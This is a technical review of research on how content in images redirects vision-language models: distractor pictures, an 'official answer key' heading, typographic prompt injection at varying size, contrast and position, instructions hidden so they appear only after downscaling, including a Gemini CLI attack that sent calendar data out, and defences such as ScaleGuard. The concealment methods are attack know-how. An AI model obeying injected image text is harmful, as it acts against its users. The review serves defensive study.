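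The experiment shows that models use an unrelated picture, but not that they were always wrong to do so. If a question asks which animal is in the picture and the substituted picture shows a dog, "dog" is a sensible answer, but the scoring counts it as wrong. The substituted picture also filled the entire image input, so it was not faint, small or peripheral.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took questions from five benchmarks, added distractor images alongside the relevant one, and tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell even when the models correctly identified which image the question was about. In Qwen2.5-VL, part of the interference came through the middle layers, where text tokens take in information from the distractor images. Training that model to give the same answers with and without distractors raised its average score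 with five distractors by 16 points.

### Pictures that judges and raters should ignore

Developers increasingly use models instead of people to label or grade material. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such model judges on 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket". The judges had to choose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, based only on the sentence. They labelled each sentence three times: without an image, with a picture of the meaning used in the sentence, and with a picture of the opposite meaning.

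Although the judges were told to ignore the picture, adding one that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of their labels, and adding one that contradicted it changed 19.4%. For comparison, deleting the instruction while keeping the picture changed 11.6%. Matching and contradicting pictures changed 10.0% and 9.1% of GPT-5.2's labels, not much more than the 7.7% changed by editing the prompt, but they changed about 40% of Qwen2-VL-7B's labels.

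When the matching and contradictory pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the pictured meaning. Agreement with human annotators was about the same without a picture (54.4%), with a matching one (53.7%) and with a contradictory one (54.7%). A test that compared only overall accuracy would have missed that roughly one label in five had changed.

Both pictures related to the phrase, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a blank or unrelated picture would have had the same effect. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) did include blank images in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, where they asked five open models to rate how easily about 2,100 English words evoke a mental image, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating is of the word in general, not of any particular picture. The table gives the models' typical error (root mean square error) against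 published human ratings. The researchers retrieved the matched photos for each word from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

| Model | Hard-to-picture words, no image | Same words, white image | Same words, matched photo | Easy-to-picture words, no image | Same words, matched photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.67 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
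| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Pixtral | 2.68 | 1.25 | 2.67 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2.34 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Photos made four of the five models worse on hard-to-picture words, mostly by pushing their ratings too high. On easy-to-picture words, photos slightly helped three models. Even the blank white image had large effects on some models, halving Pixtral's error on hard-to-picture words and raising LLaVA-1.5's by 0.6 points.

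Poor matches between photos and words are part of the explanation, since annotators found a clear match for only 21% of the hard-to-picture words in a sample. But the photos affected people less when fifty participants rated 500 of the words with either a white image or a photo. Unrelated photos raised human ratings by 0.05 points on average and the models' ratings by 0.30 to 1.65. Photos that clearly matched the word raised human ratings by 0.51 points and the models' by 0.52 to 1.91. Some influence is therefore normal, but the photos raised most of the models' ratings too much.

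Adding a sentence saying the image might be irrelevant reduced Qwen2.5-VL's errors on hard-to-picture words. In a similar task, rating how concrete words are, the same sentence made the ratings of concrete words slightly worse. Telling a model to disregard an image can also make it ignore useful information.

In both studies the pictures were full-size and easy to see. They were incidental only because the task concerned the words alone.

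### An official heading

The smallest change in these experiments was to the heading on a card. In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, each with two defensible answers. Dessai first asked each of three commercial models every question five times without hints, and kept the questions on which at least four of the five answers agreed. The model then received an image in which a student had given the model's usual answer and a card gave the opposite one. The prompt told it to solve the problem independently and ignore any student answer, review or official key.

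The versions below differ only in the card's heading, so this was a paired test. The table shows how often the models chose the card's answer on the 45 questions that all three had answered consistently.

| Card heading | All three | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 5.4% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Peer review | 7.2% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% |
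| Teacher review | 12.3% | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Official answer key | 24.9% | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% |

Cue following means choosing the answer that an added hint or mark points to. Changing the heading from "alternative answer" to "official answer key" raised cue following by 19.5 points (95% interval 13.6 to 25.7). The change for peer review was too small to distinguish from chance.

Following the answer key was an error here because the user had explicitly ruled it out, although keys are usually right and following one would often be sensible. The experiment doesn't measure lost accuracy, since both answers were defensible. In a separate informal test on questions with a correct answer, Dessai found cases where two other Gemini models followed a wrong key, but did not count them. The models had to answer without explanation, so the results don't show whether they would have mentioned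 the heading.

The heading took up little of the image and was incidental under the instructions, but it was ordinary legible text, neither faint nor hidden, on the card with the competing answer. Incidental image properties can also change whether a model refuses a request, which makes them relevant to safety evaluations.

### Varying how visible the cue is

A few studies vary how prominent a natural cue is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can pick it up. In experiments, the extent, colour and fineness of a background pattern affected how much image classifiers came to rely on it. The classifiers could rely more on an easily available cue than on a more predictive one.

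This suggests that a less prominent cue is less likely to become a shortcut. But a cue that people can barely see may still be available to a model, because some models are more sensitive than people to fine patterns. Degrading the training images doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut.

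Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on vision-language models, in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*. They used an image generator to add one to four objects to each of 4,050 photos that had a single main object, then asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify the main object. The added objects did the most harm when they suggested a different category, such as a birdcage beside a vehicle. Objects that fitted the main one, such as a birdcage beside a bird, did little or none.

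Accuracy fell further when the distractors were larger or more numerous. The models didn't reason at greater length when there were more distractors, so the length of their reasoning couldn't be used to detect this drop in accuracy. The size result is consistent with content having more influence when it is easier to see, but a larger object also covers more visual tokens and replaces more of the background. Human checkers had to confirm that every inserted object belonged to its intended category, so even the smallest objects were visible to people who looked for them.

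## How visible must text in an image be to redirect a model?

No single threshold applies to all models. In the cleanest test of size, which used black letters on a white image 1,024 pixels wide, text began to redirect models at a font size of about 8 to 10 pixels, and sizes above 12 added little effect. Text that nearly matched its background stopped working on two of three commercial models from 2026 but lost almost none of its effect on the third. Studies disagree about which position works best. All these results depend on both whether a model can read the text and how it interprets the text.

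### Label, evidence or instruction

A model may treat a word in an image as a label for what the image shows, as evidence about it, or as an instruction.

Text in an image can start to redirect a model in the image encoder. Many encoders are derived from CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. About half the images in LAION-2B, a public collection used to train such models, reportedly contain text. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) report in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* that adding a word to an image moves the image's vector towards the meaning of that word. They printed 579 one-word class names on photos that a version of CLIP had classified correctly. Errors were more common when the model already gave the false label and the photo a higher similarity score.

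In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models whether images were real photos or AI-generated. They added one line of text to each image: two random words, a label such as "REAL", an instruction to give a certain answer, or a file path containing the word "real" or "fake". The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each kind of text reversed in one of their two image collections.

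| Added text | GPT-5.4, real called fake | GPT-5.4, fake called real | Claude Sonnet 5, real called fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Label | 33 | 45 | 61 | 37 |
| Instruction | 33 | 58 | 35 | 40 |
| File path | 80 | 17 | 97 | 14 |

The instruction had a larger effect than random words with the same number of characters, so the difference came from its meaning and not from covering part of the picture. The file path contained no command, but it was the most effective text for making real photos seem fake. It was much less effective at making fake images seem real, and in one example a model dismissed a path indicating that the image was authentic as misleading. The models therefore seem to have treated the path as evidence. Reasoning before answering usually made them easier to mislead, with attacks succeeding more often in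 42 of 48 comparisons.

Text can also change how a model describes what it sees. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) overlaid a false "no bleeding" message on ten surgical clips that showed bleeding. They asked four models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. The message led to errors in these assessments too. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was right about the flow in 37% of cases, down from 73% without the message. The researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception, but the models may instead have chosen a verdict first and written the assessments to fit it.

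A message styled as device information misled o4-mini-high as much as the conspicuous overlay did, with accuracy at 50% in both cases. Small red text lowered accuracy less, to 73% from 80% on the clean clips. Clearly visible text may therefore escape a person's suspicion if it looks as if it belongs there. The device-style message misled the other three models less than the overlay did. Ten clips are too few for precise comparisons.

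A model can read an instruction in an image without obeying it. Zhu (2025) put a plainly visible command on a photo of a tiger in a preliminary test for *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*. Every model tested could transcribe the command, but only the larger ones obeyed it. A broader test by Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, had similar results for Qwen2.5-VL, which obeyed 0.3% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 90% with 72 billion. However, InternVL2.5 obeyed less often at the larger size, 26% of the time with 38 billion parameters and 2% with 78 billion.

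Text in an image is also less likely to redirect a model when the user has made a real request. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model with a specific question to answer may treat the text as part of the document, and so read it without following it as an instruction.

### Size

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) has the most detailed figures on size. The study rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white 1024×1024-pixel images and tested four models with twelve font sizes. The table gives the attack success rate, here the percentage of requests the model complied with, for some of those sizes and for the same requests typed as ordinary text.

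| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 12 pixels | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Success rose steeply with text size, then levelled off at about 10 to 12 pixels. At 6 pixels, Qwen3-VL-4B still complied with 24% of the requests, half its peak rate.

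Once the text is legible, the success rate depends mostly on which requests the model refuses. GPT-4o and Claude complied much more often when the same requests were sent as text rather than in an image, and enlarging the letters didn't eliminate the difference. The accompanying prompt gave the model no competing task and told it to follow the instructions in the image. The experiment shows when models can read and act on small text, but not when such text can override a user's request.

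The researchers also looked for a way to predict success without querying the target model. An embedding model converts an image $I$ and a typed text $p$ into vectors $E(I)$ and $E(p)$, and they measured the distance between the two after scaling each to length 1:

$$d(p,I) = \left\lVert \frac{E(I)}{\lVert E(I)\rVert} - \frac{E(p)}{\lVert E(p)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

With one embedding model, the average distance between an image and its own text fell from 1.265 when the text was 6 pixels in size to 1.090 at 28 pixels. For vectors of length 1, the distance $d$ and cosine similarity $s$ are related by $d^2 = 2 - 2s$, so the similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve sizes, greater distance went with lower success, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 depending on the embedding model and the target.

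This distance is a better guide to whether a model can read the text than to whether it will follow it. From 12 to 28 pixels, the distance kept falling while the success rate stayed about the same. Of the four types of request, the one with the smallest distance never succeeded against GPT-4o when presented as an image.

Size had a different effect when the model also had a user's question to answer. Chen and colleagues asked models about a document and counted an attack as successful only if the model called a tool the attacker chose with exactly the right details. At 8 pixels, the attack worked 7% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on GPT-5.5. At 20 pixels, the rates were 32% and 42%, and both reached 47% when the attack sentence filled one line across the page. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no clear threshold, with rates between 65% and 88% at every size. All three models are older than GPT-6.1,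 Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, which did well at finding small symbols.

Enlarging text may increase its influence even after it becomes legible. Lee and colleagues varied the font size from 2% to 10% of an image's shorter side for Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++, two models trained to detect AI-generated images. The average success rate rose from 22.7% to 36.6%. On a 1,024-pixel image, 2% would be about 20 pixels, well above the size at which Balakrishnan's results levelled off. But some of the images were probably smaller, so poor legibility may explain part of the rise.

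These thresholds apply to the image after resizing. The 12-pixel line in the desktop screenshot shrinks to 4.6 pixels in Claude's standard tier but stays at 12 pixels at GPT-6 Astra's default setting. Judging by the black-on-white tests, dark text would probably be too small at 4.6 pixels and large enough at 12, but the line in the screenshot is pale.

### Contrast

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, halving the contrast of 20-pixel black text on white changed the success rate little, from 18.0% to 14.9% for Claude and from 74.5% to 75.4% for Mistral. People can still read such text easily, so this is not a test of faint text. Heavy blur had a much larger effect, cutting Claude's rate to 0.7% and Mistral's to 26.7%.

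Chen and colleagues printed the attack text on a strip whose colour ranged in six steps from black to nearly the colour of the page. Between the highest and lowest contrast, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0% for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the fourth step, Claude's rate was already 0%, while GPT-5.5's was 13%. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 failed to read the faint text or read it and ignored it.

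Lee and colleagues varied the opacity of the added text, which is how completely it covers the picture behind it. The success rate for the two specialised detectors was 12.5% at an opacity of 0.05, 24.4% at 0.20 and 34.3% at 0.95, so more than half of the increase came between 0.05 and 0.20.

For comparison with the 12.5%, nearly opaque random words reversed an average of about 12% of the same detectors' correct answers in the main experiment, which used more images. Almost all of those errors were generated images that the detectors called real once the words were added. Without a test of equally faint random words, it's unclear how much of the effect at 0.05 came from the meaning of the text.

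Older models also differed in their response to low-contrast text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) added text to 18 images of cancers, telling the model to report a healthy organ. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of the tumours when the text was conspicuous and 14% when it was low-contrast. It missed 35% with no text, so there is no sign that the low-contrast text misled it, and chance variation was evidently large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% with conspicuous text and 33% with low-contrast text. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, the two kinds of text were about equally harmful.

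One study found an OpenAI model vulnerable to pale text, while another found that a later OpenAI model resisted it. The two studies defined low contrast differently, but it would still be unwise to assume that a company's next model will have the same contrast threshold as its last.

### Text blended into its background

Attackers can also match the colour of the letters to the picture behind them. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this on everyday photos, with GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the target. The model received only the image, and an attack succeeded if the model output a fixed string.

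- Adjusting the colour of each pixel under the letters by a small amount, which hid the text best, worked at most 10% of the time.
- Giving each letter the average colour of the patch behind it, made slightly lighter or darker, worked up to 19% of the time, or 25% when the text was spread over several regions.
- Giving all the letters one colour close to the average of the whole region worked 41% of the time, or 64% when the text also named the objects in the photo.

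In an earlier test with bright purple letters, the most effective wordings succeeded every time. So blending the text into the picture made the attack less successful in every case, especially where the text kept the picture's texture. The researchers think too much blending destroys the structure that a model needs to recognise letters. A single flat colour preserves that structure, but it may make the letters easier for a person to see. The paper describes the text as nearly invisible but reports no test with viewers.

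Zhu instead set a strict limit on how far any pixel could change. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the limit is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon,$$

where $i$ runs over the colour values of all the pixels. LLaVA-NeXT-72B had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options in 500 photos, and the hidden text named one of the wrong breeds. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255, or about 3% of the full colour range, the model chose that breed in 27% of cases with one copy of the text and 38% with eight. At 32/255, about 13% of the range, the rates were 69% and 76%. The model answered 91% of questions correctly without any added text, so it would have picked a given wrong breed only about 3% of the time.

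These are the best results from five font sizes, so a typical attempt would do worse. A small $\epsilon$ also doesn't guarantee that text is invisible. The method placed letters where the background was most uniform to keep them clear for the model, and a person would probably spot them most easily there too.

### Position

The studies don't agree on where text has the most effect. The table compares four of them.

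| Study | What the text had to do | Models | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reverse a verdict of real or fake | Two specialised detectors | 34% to 38% on average across six positions |
| Chen and colleagues | Trigger an exact tool call despite an unrelated question | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% to 85% at the top, 0% to 63% elsewhere |
| Cheng and colleagues | Replace the answer with one chosen word | 12 open models | Best position varied by model |
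| Nagaraja and colleagues | Produce a fixed string, with no user question | GPT-4-turbo | Top right and bottom middle worked best |

Lee and colleagues' averages hid some variation. One detector was easiest to mislead from the bottom centre (41%) and the other from the top right (40%), but neither detector's rate varied by more than about 10 points across positions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, moving the text from the top to the centre cut the success rate from 47% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47% to 0% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the least affected, with a drop from 85% to 63%.

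The difference in task probably explains much of this. To reverse its verdict, a detector only has to take the text into account, and a claim about the picture is relevant wherever it appears. A tool call unrelated to the user's question is a much longer and more exact output, so it can fail if the text's influence weakens even slightly. The models also differ. Cheng and colleagues tested twelve models on the same task, and moving the text raised the success rate for some and lowered it for others. One such move raised LLaVA-1.6-72B's rate from 58% to 69% and lowered Ovis2-34B's from 38% to 14%.

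Layout also matters, because the top of a document often has an empty margin, while text in the middle has to stand out from the document's own words. At the side of a page, a long sentence may need smaller letters or more lines. Chen and colleagues used the top position in all their other experiments, so their wording may have suited it best. Their result is good evidence that position can matter a lot, but not that the top is the most dangerous place in every image.

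### Defences

Chen and colleagues tested seven defences against attacks that had succeeded on the undefended models. Some defences change the image, some add instructions for the model, and some use a second model to extract the text. The table shows how often each attack still triggered the tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
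| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tell it to use only tools the user asked for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Compress the image heavily | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge the image again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Supply extracted text with suspected attacks removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Supply all extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

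The results fit the rendering experiments. GPT-5.5, which needed large, clear text, benefited most from blurring the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed text at almost any size or contrast, benefited little from blurring but a lot from instructions about how to treat the text. Making text harder to read is therefore a poor defence for a model that reads faint text well, and it would also remove small print that the user needs.

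No defence brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models. The figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers did not run adaptive attacks, which would revise the text in response to each defence.

Image processing can even make attacks succeed more often, as it did for the two detectors when Lee and colleagues compressed or shrank their images. The processing had probably removed fine visual evidence the detectors needed, since they also made more mistakes on clean images.

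Simple instructions helped less in other studies. Cheng and colleagues asked models to ignore any text in the image, which reduced the success rate of one attack from 60% to 12% for GPT-4o but only from 67% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clusmann and colleagues told models to behave ethically, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved. Its rate of successful attacks fell from 65% to 28%.

### Do models read whatever people cannot see?

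Cheng and colleagues put near-black text on black and near-white text on white, with a brightness difference of only about 2% of the full range. Most of the models they tested could transcribe it exactly. An image file records such small differences precisely, even if a screen doesn't show them or a person can't see them. But a model that can transcribe faint text when asked may not obey it during another task. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not act on the faintest text.

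Models also miss words that people can read. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hid words in more than 4,500 images in three ways: by arranging objects into letters, by composing a scene whose overall shape suggested a word, and by softly darkening parts of a picture. Four people who knew to look for hidden words found 96% to 98% of them. The best of 12 models found 2.1% of the words formed by a scene's composition. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 74% of the words made of objects but only 4% of those made by darkening, although it read all of them when they were shown as plain black text.

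People did better than models partly because they knew what to look for. In a separate test, 114 participants who had not been told about hidden words judged whether posts containing these images were harmful, and they were right 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of image and the device. Training also helped one model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such images raised its recognition of hidden words by about 56 points.

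The kind of pattern may matter more than how faint it is. The darkened letters had soft edges and changed the brightness by up to half, while the near-black text had sharp edges and barely changed it.

A direct comparison supports this explanation. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which each position held two different letters, one drawn in thin outlines and the other formed by soft shading. At 512×512 pixels, ten people read both texts in full in 96% of the images. Six recent commercial models, given a description of the two layers, read 94% to nearly 100% of the outlined texts but at most 1% of the shaded ones. Sometimes a model got a few of the shaded letters right and guessed the rest.

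When the researchers shrank the images to 64×64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and neither people nor models could read them. The models then read 94% to 100% of the shaded texts, about as well as people did. Resizing can therefore change which of two messages in an image a model reads, though the study used only one style of lettering and two sizes, and didn't test either layer by itself. Attackers can exploit this effect with text that appears only in the smaller copy.

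## How can an image carry content that its viewers do not see?

An image can carry text that appears only when software shrinks the image, and the user usually never sees the smaller copy. Security researchers used such text to get a Google tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. An image can also carry thousands of tiny pixel changes that people barely notice but that an attacker has calculated to alter a model's output. These changes can make leading models misdescribe a picture, but there is little evidence that they can make those models output an exact phrase.

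### When a few pixels decide the smaller image

Suppose software shrinks an image from 2048×2048 to 512×512 pixels before a model receives it. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour reduction, copies one pixel from each 4×4 block and discards the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixels are copied can put a message in them and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

Nearest-neighbour reduction can shrink a block of 16 pixels to one by copying a single pixel from the block. If an attacker blackens that pixel in a white block, the reduced pixel is black. A method that averages the block instead produces a very pale grey, with a brightness of 239 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To get black from the averaging method, the attacker would have to blacken all 16 pixels, a change that anyone looking at the full-size image could see.

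Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why such attacks succeed, a year after Xiao and colleagues had demonstrated one. If the software shrinks an image by a factor of $\beta$ along each side, and each new pixel draws on $\sigma$ old pixels along each side, then the share of the image that affects the result is

$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

The share falls with the square of the reduction factor, so an attacker can leave more pixels unchanged when the original image is larger. The table applies the formula to a reduction by a factor of four for the versions of three common software libraries (OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow) that the researchers examined.

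| Resizing method | Old pixels used per side, $\sigma$ | Share of the image that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 6.25% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | At most 25% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | Up to 100%, with very unequal weights |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 8 | 100%, with unequal weights |
| Area averaging | 4 | 100%, with equal weights |

So two programs can both use "bilinear" resizing and differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

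The researchers took 600 pairs of pictures and altered the first of each pair so that it would turn into the second when shrunk. An image classifier then recognised the second picture almost every time. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. For the attack to work, people must also not notice the second picture at full size, so the researchers showed altered images to 36 participants. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the second picture once the reduction factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted it, because the attack had to change so much of the image.

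Area averaging was the safest existing resizing method. The researchers also designed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing method would use with the median of its neighbours. The filter stopped every ordinary attack. Attackers who knew about it could beat it only by changing so many pixels that people usually noticed.

These defences protect only the resizing step. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most of them fail when the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the model that receives the smaller image. Detection may be more dependable than repair. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliably detecting attacks that replace the entire reduced image, even when the attacker adapted to the detector.

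### From classifiers to Google's products

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the original research, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. The classifiers of the time could only mislabel a picture, whereas a vision-language model can read text and, if it has tools, act on it.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how instructions can be hidden in an image. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The instructions appeared when the software shrank the image, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

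The user had no preview of the smaller image. The assistant also didn't ask for permission, because its connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, was set by default to approve every action automatically. The theft therefore depended on that setting as well as the hidden text.

The company reports that similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers) and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size image rather than the version the model received. The post shows that the attacks were possible but gives no success rates.

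An attack has to match the way a product resizes images, so Trail of Bits first had to identify each product's method. It still advises developers not to rely on finding a safer resizing method. It recommends limiting upload size instead of shrinking images, and showing users the exact image that the model receives. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft even after the model had read the instructions.

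### Patterns that averaging reveals

Averaging protects against a message held in a few scattered pixels, but it can expose one made of broad areas of light and shade. At full size, fine texture such as leaves or brickwork makes the broad pattern harder to see. Shrinking the image averages out the texture and leaves the pattern. This is why the models described in the previous section could read softly shaded letters only after researchers reduced the images to 64×64 pixels.

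Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 112 generated scenes that each contained a hidden word or object. At full size, no model recognised more than 2% of the words or 6% of the objects. Even when the researchers asked whether a particular word or shape was present, no model scored above 11%. When they shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model recognised at least 91% of the words and 91% of the objects.

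The researchers had made the hidden content strong enough for people to find by squinting or viewing the picture from a distance, so the images concealed it from models more than from people. When a model missed a word that a person could see, resizing the image could make the word legible to the model too.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect could deliver instructions. They used an image generator, with feedback from an open Qwen model, to blend instructions into 300 textured scenes. They then tested the images, without further changes, on four commercial models that had not been used to make them.

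An attempt counted as a success if the model did not report the instruction from the 512×512 image but did report it from a smaller copy. "Hidden" therefore means the model didn't report the text at full size. The researchers don't claim that people couldn't see it.

For comparison, the last column of the table shows how wide a 512-pixel picture on the 4K desktop would be after a service shrank the whole screenshot under the resizing rules from the first section.

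| Width of the smaller copy | Average success | Setting with a similar result on the 4K screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% | GPT-6 Astra, low (68 pixels) |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% | None of those listed |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% | Claude, standard tier (194 pixels) |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% | Claude, high-resolution tier (343 pixels) |

The effect is strong only when an image shrinks a great deal. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra's low setting is the riskiest and that its default is the least risky, because it keeps the screenshot at full size. But the researchers didn't test these settings, and the effect may differ between a picture within a screenshot and one sent alone.

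At 64 pixels, the four models had similar rates, from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus. At 128 pixels, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was still 31%, compared with 7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the 5.6% at 336 pixels may be variation between answers, since a phrase that appears by chance in a model's second description but not its first would also count as a success.

These figures only measure whether the models read the text, because the researchers asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. To measure whether models obey such text, the researchers placed the images on web pages and had two AI agents use the pages.

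| Agent | Reported the instruction, baseline | Reported it, hidden-text images | Took a relevant harmful action, baseline | Took one, hidden-text images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3% | 67.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 30.3% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The agents noticed the instructions far more often than they acted on them. If each condition used all 300 images, harmful actions rose by only five or six cases per agent, which could be due to chance. The researchers describe the result as evidence of influence but not of reliable hijacking.

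### ScaleGuard

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhao and colleagues tried five ordinary ways of cleaning up an image: area averaging, a median filter, compression, blurring and random masking. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without them and 67% to 69% with them. The averaging and median methods resemble those that had stopped the earlier attacks on classifiers. They failed here because they preserve the broad pattern, which contained the message.

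The team's own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text that a model reads in an image at different sizes. The model reads the 512-pixel image and nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resampling methods. If text that is absent from the large image appears consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the image. The researchers set its thresholds on one group of images and tested it on others. They then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining against it.

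| Test | Attack success without ScaleGuard | With ScaleGuard | Attack images rejected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 61.4% | 24.3% | 28 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Adaptive attack | 42.5% | 15.0% | 11 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The adaptive attack got more of its images past the detector, but fewer of them worked. A more determined attacker would retrain many times, so one round of retraining is weak evidence of how long the protection would last.

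The results also depended on how the judge counted partial readings. With a judge that required an exact match, ScaleGuard cut the ordinary attack's success from 15.7% to 5.7%. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 clean images, but with a sample of that size, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Each check requires a model to read ten versions of the image, and the researchers did not measure the delay this adds.

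Showing the user the smaller copy might work just as well against this kind of attack, because people could read the shaded letters at 64 pixels about as well as models could. This defense needs a person to check the copy, so it would not protect an agent that browses alone.

### Different images that reach the model as one

Resizing can also erase a difference that a person sees clearly. If the software averages neighbouring pairs of pixels, a pair with brightness 100 and 100 becomes a single pixel of brightness 100, and so does a pair with brightness 60 and 140. The model receives the same value for both, even though the first pair looks flat grey and the second has a visible edge.

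Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built whole images on this principle. The resizing software in their study does its arithmetic in whole numbers, so they could search for changes that cancel out exactly. If $K$ stands for the resizing calculation before its final rounding, then two images $x_0$ and $x_1$ become identical when

$$K(x_1 - x_0) = 0.$$

The researchers made pairs of images for which the same question has opposite correct answers. Their program then checked that everything the model would receive was identical, bit for bit, for the two images. When they rounded 72 approximate solutions from ordinary decimal arithmetic, about 1% of the output values still differed, and none of the pairs matched.

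Such pairs were possible in 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined, and they proved that their method could not produce any in the other three. Area averaging also allows exact matches at the whole-number reduction factors they studied, even though it resists the attacks that Quiring and colleagues studied.

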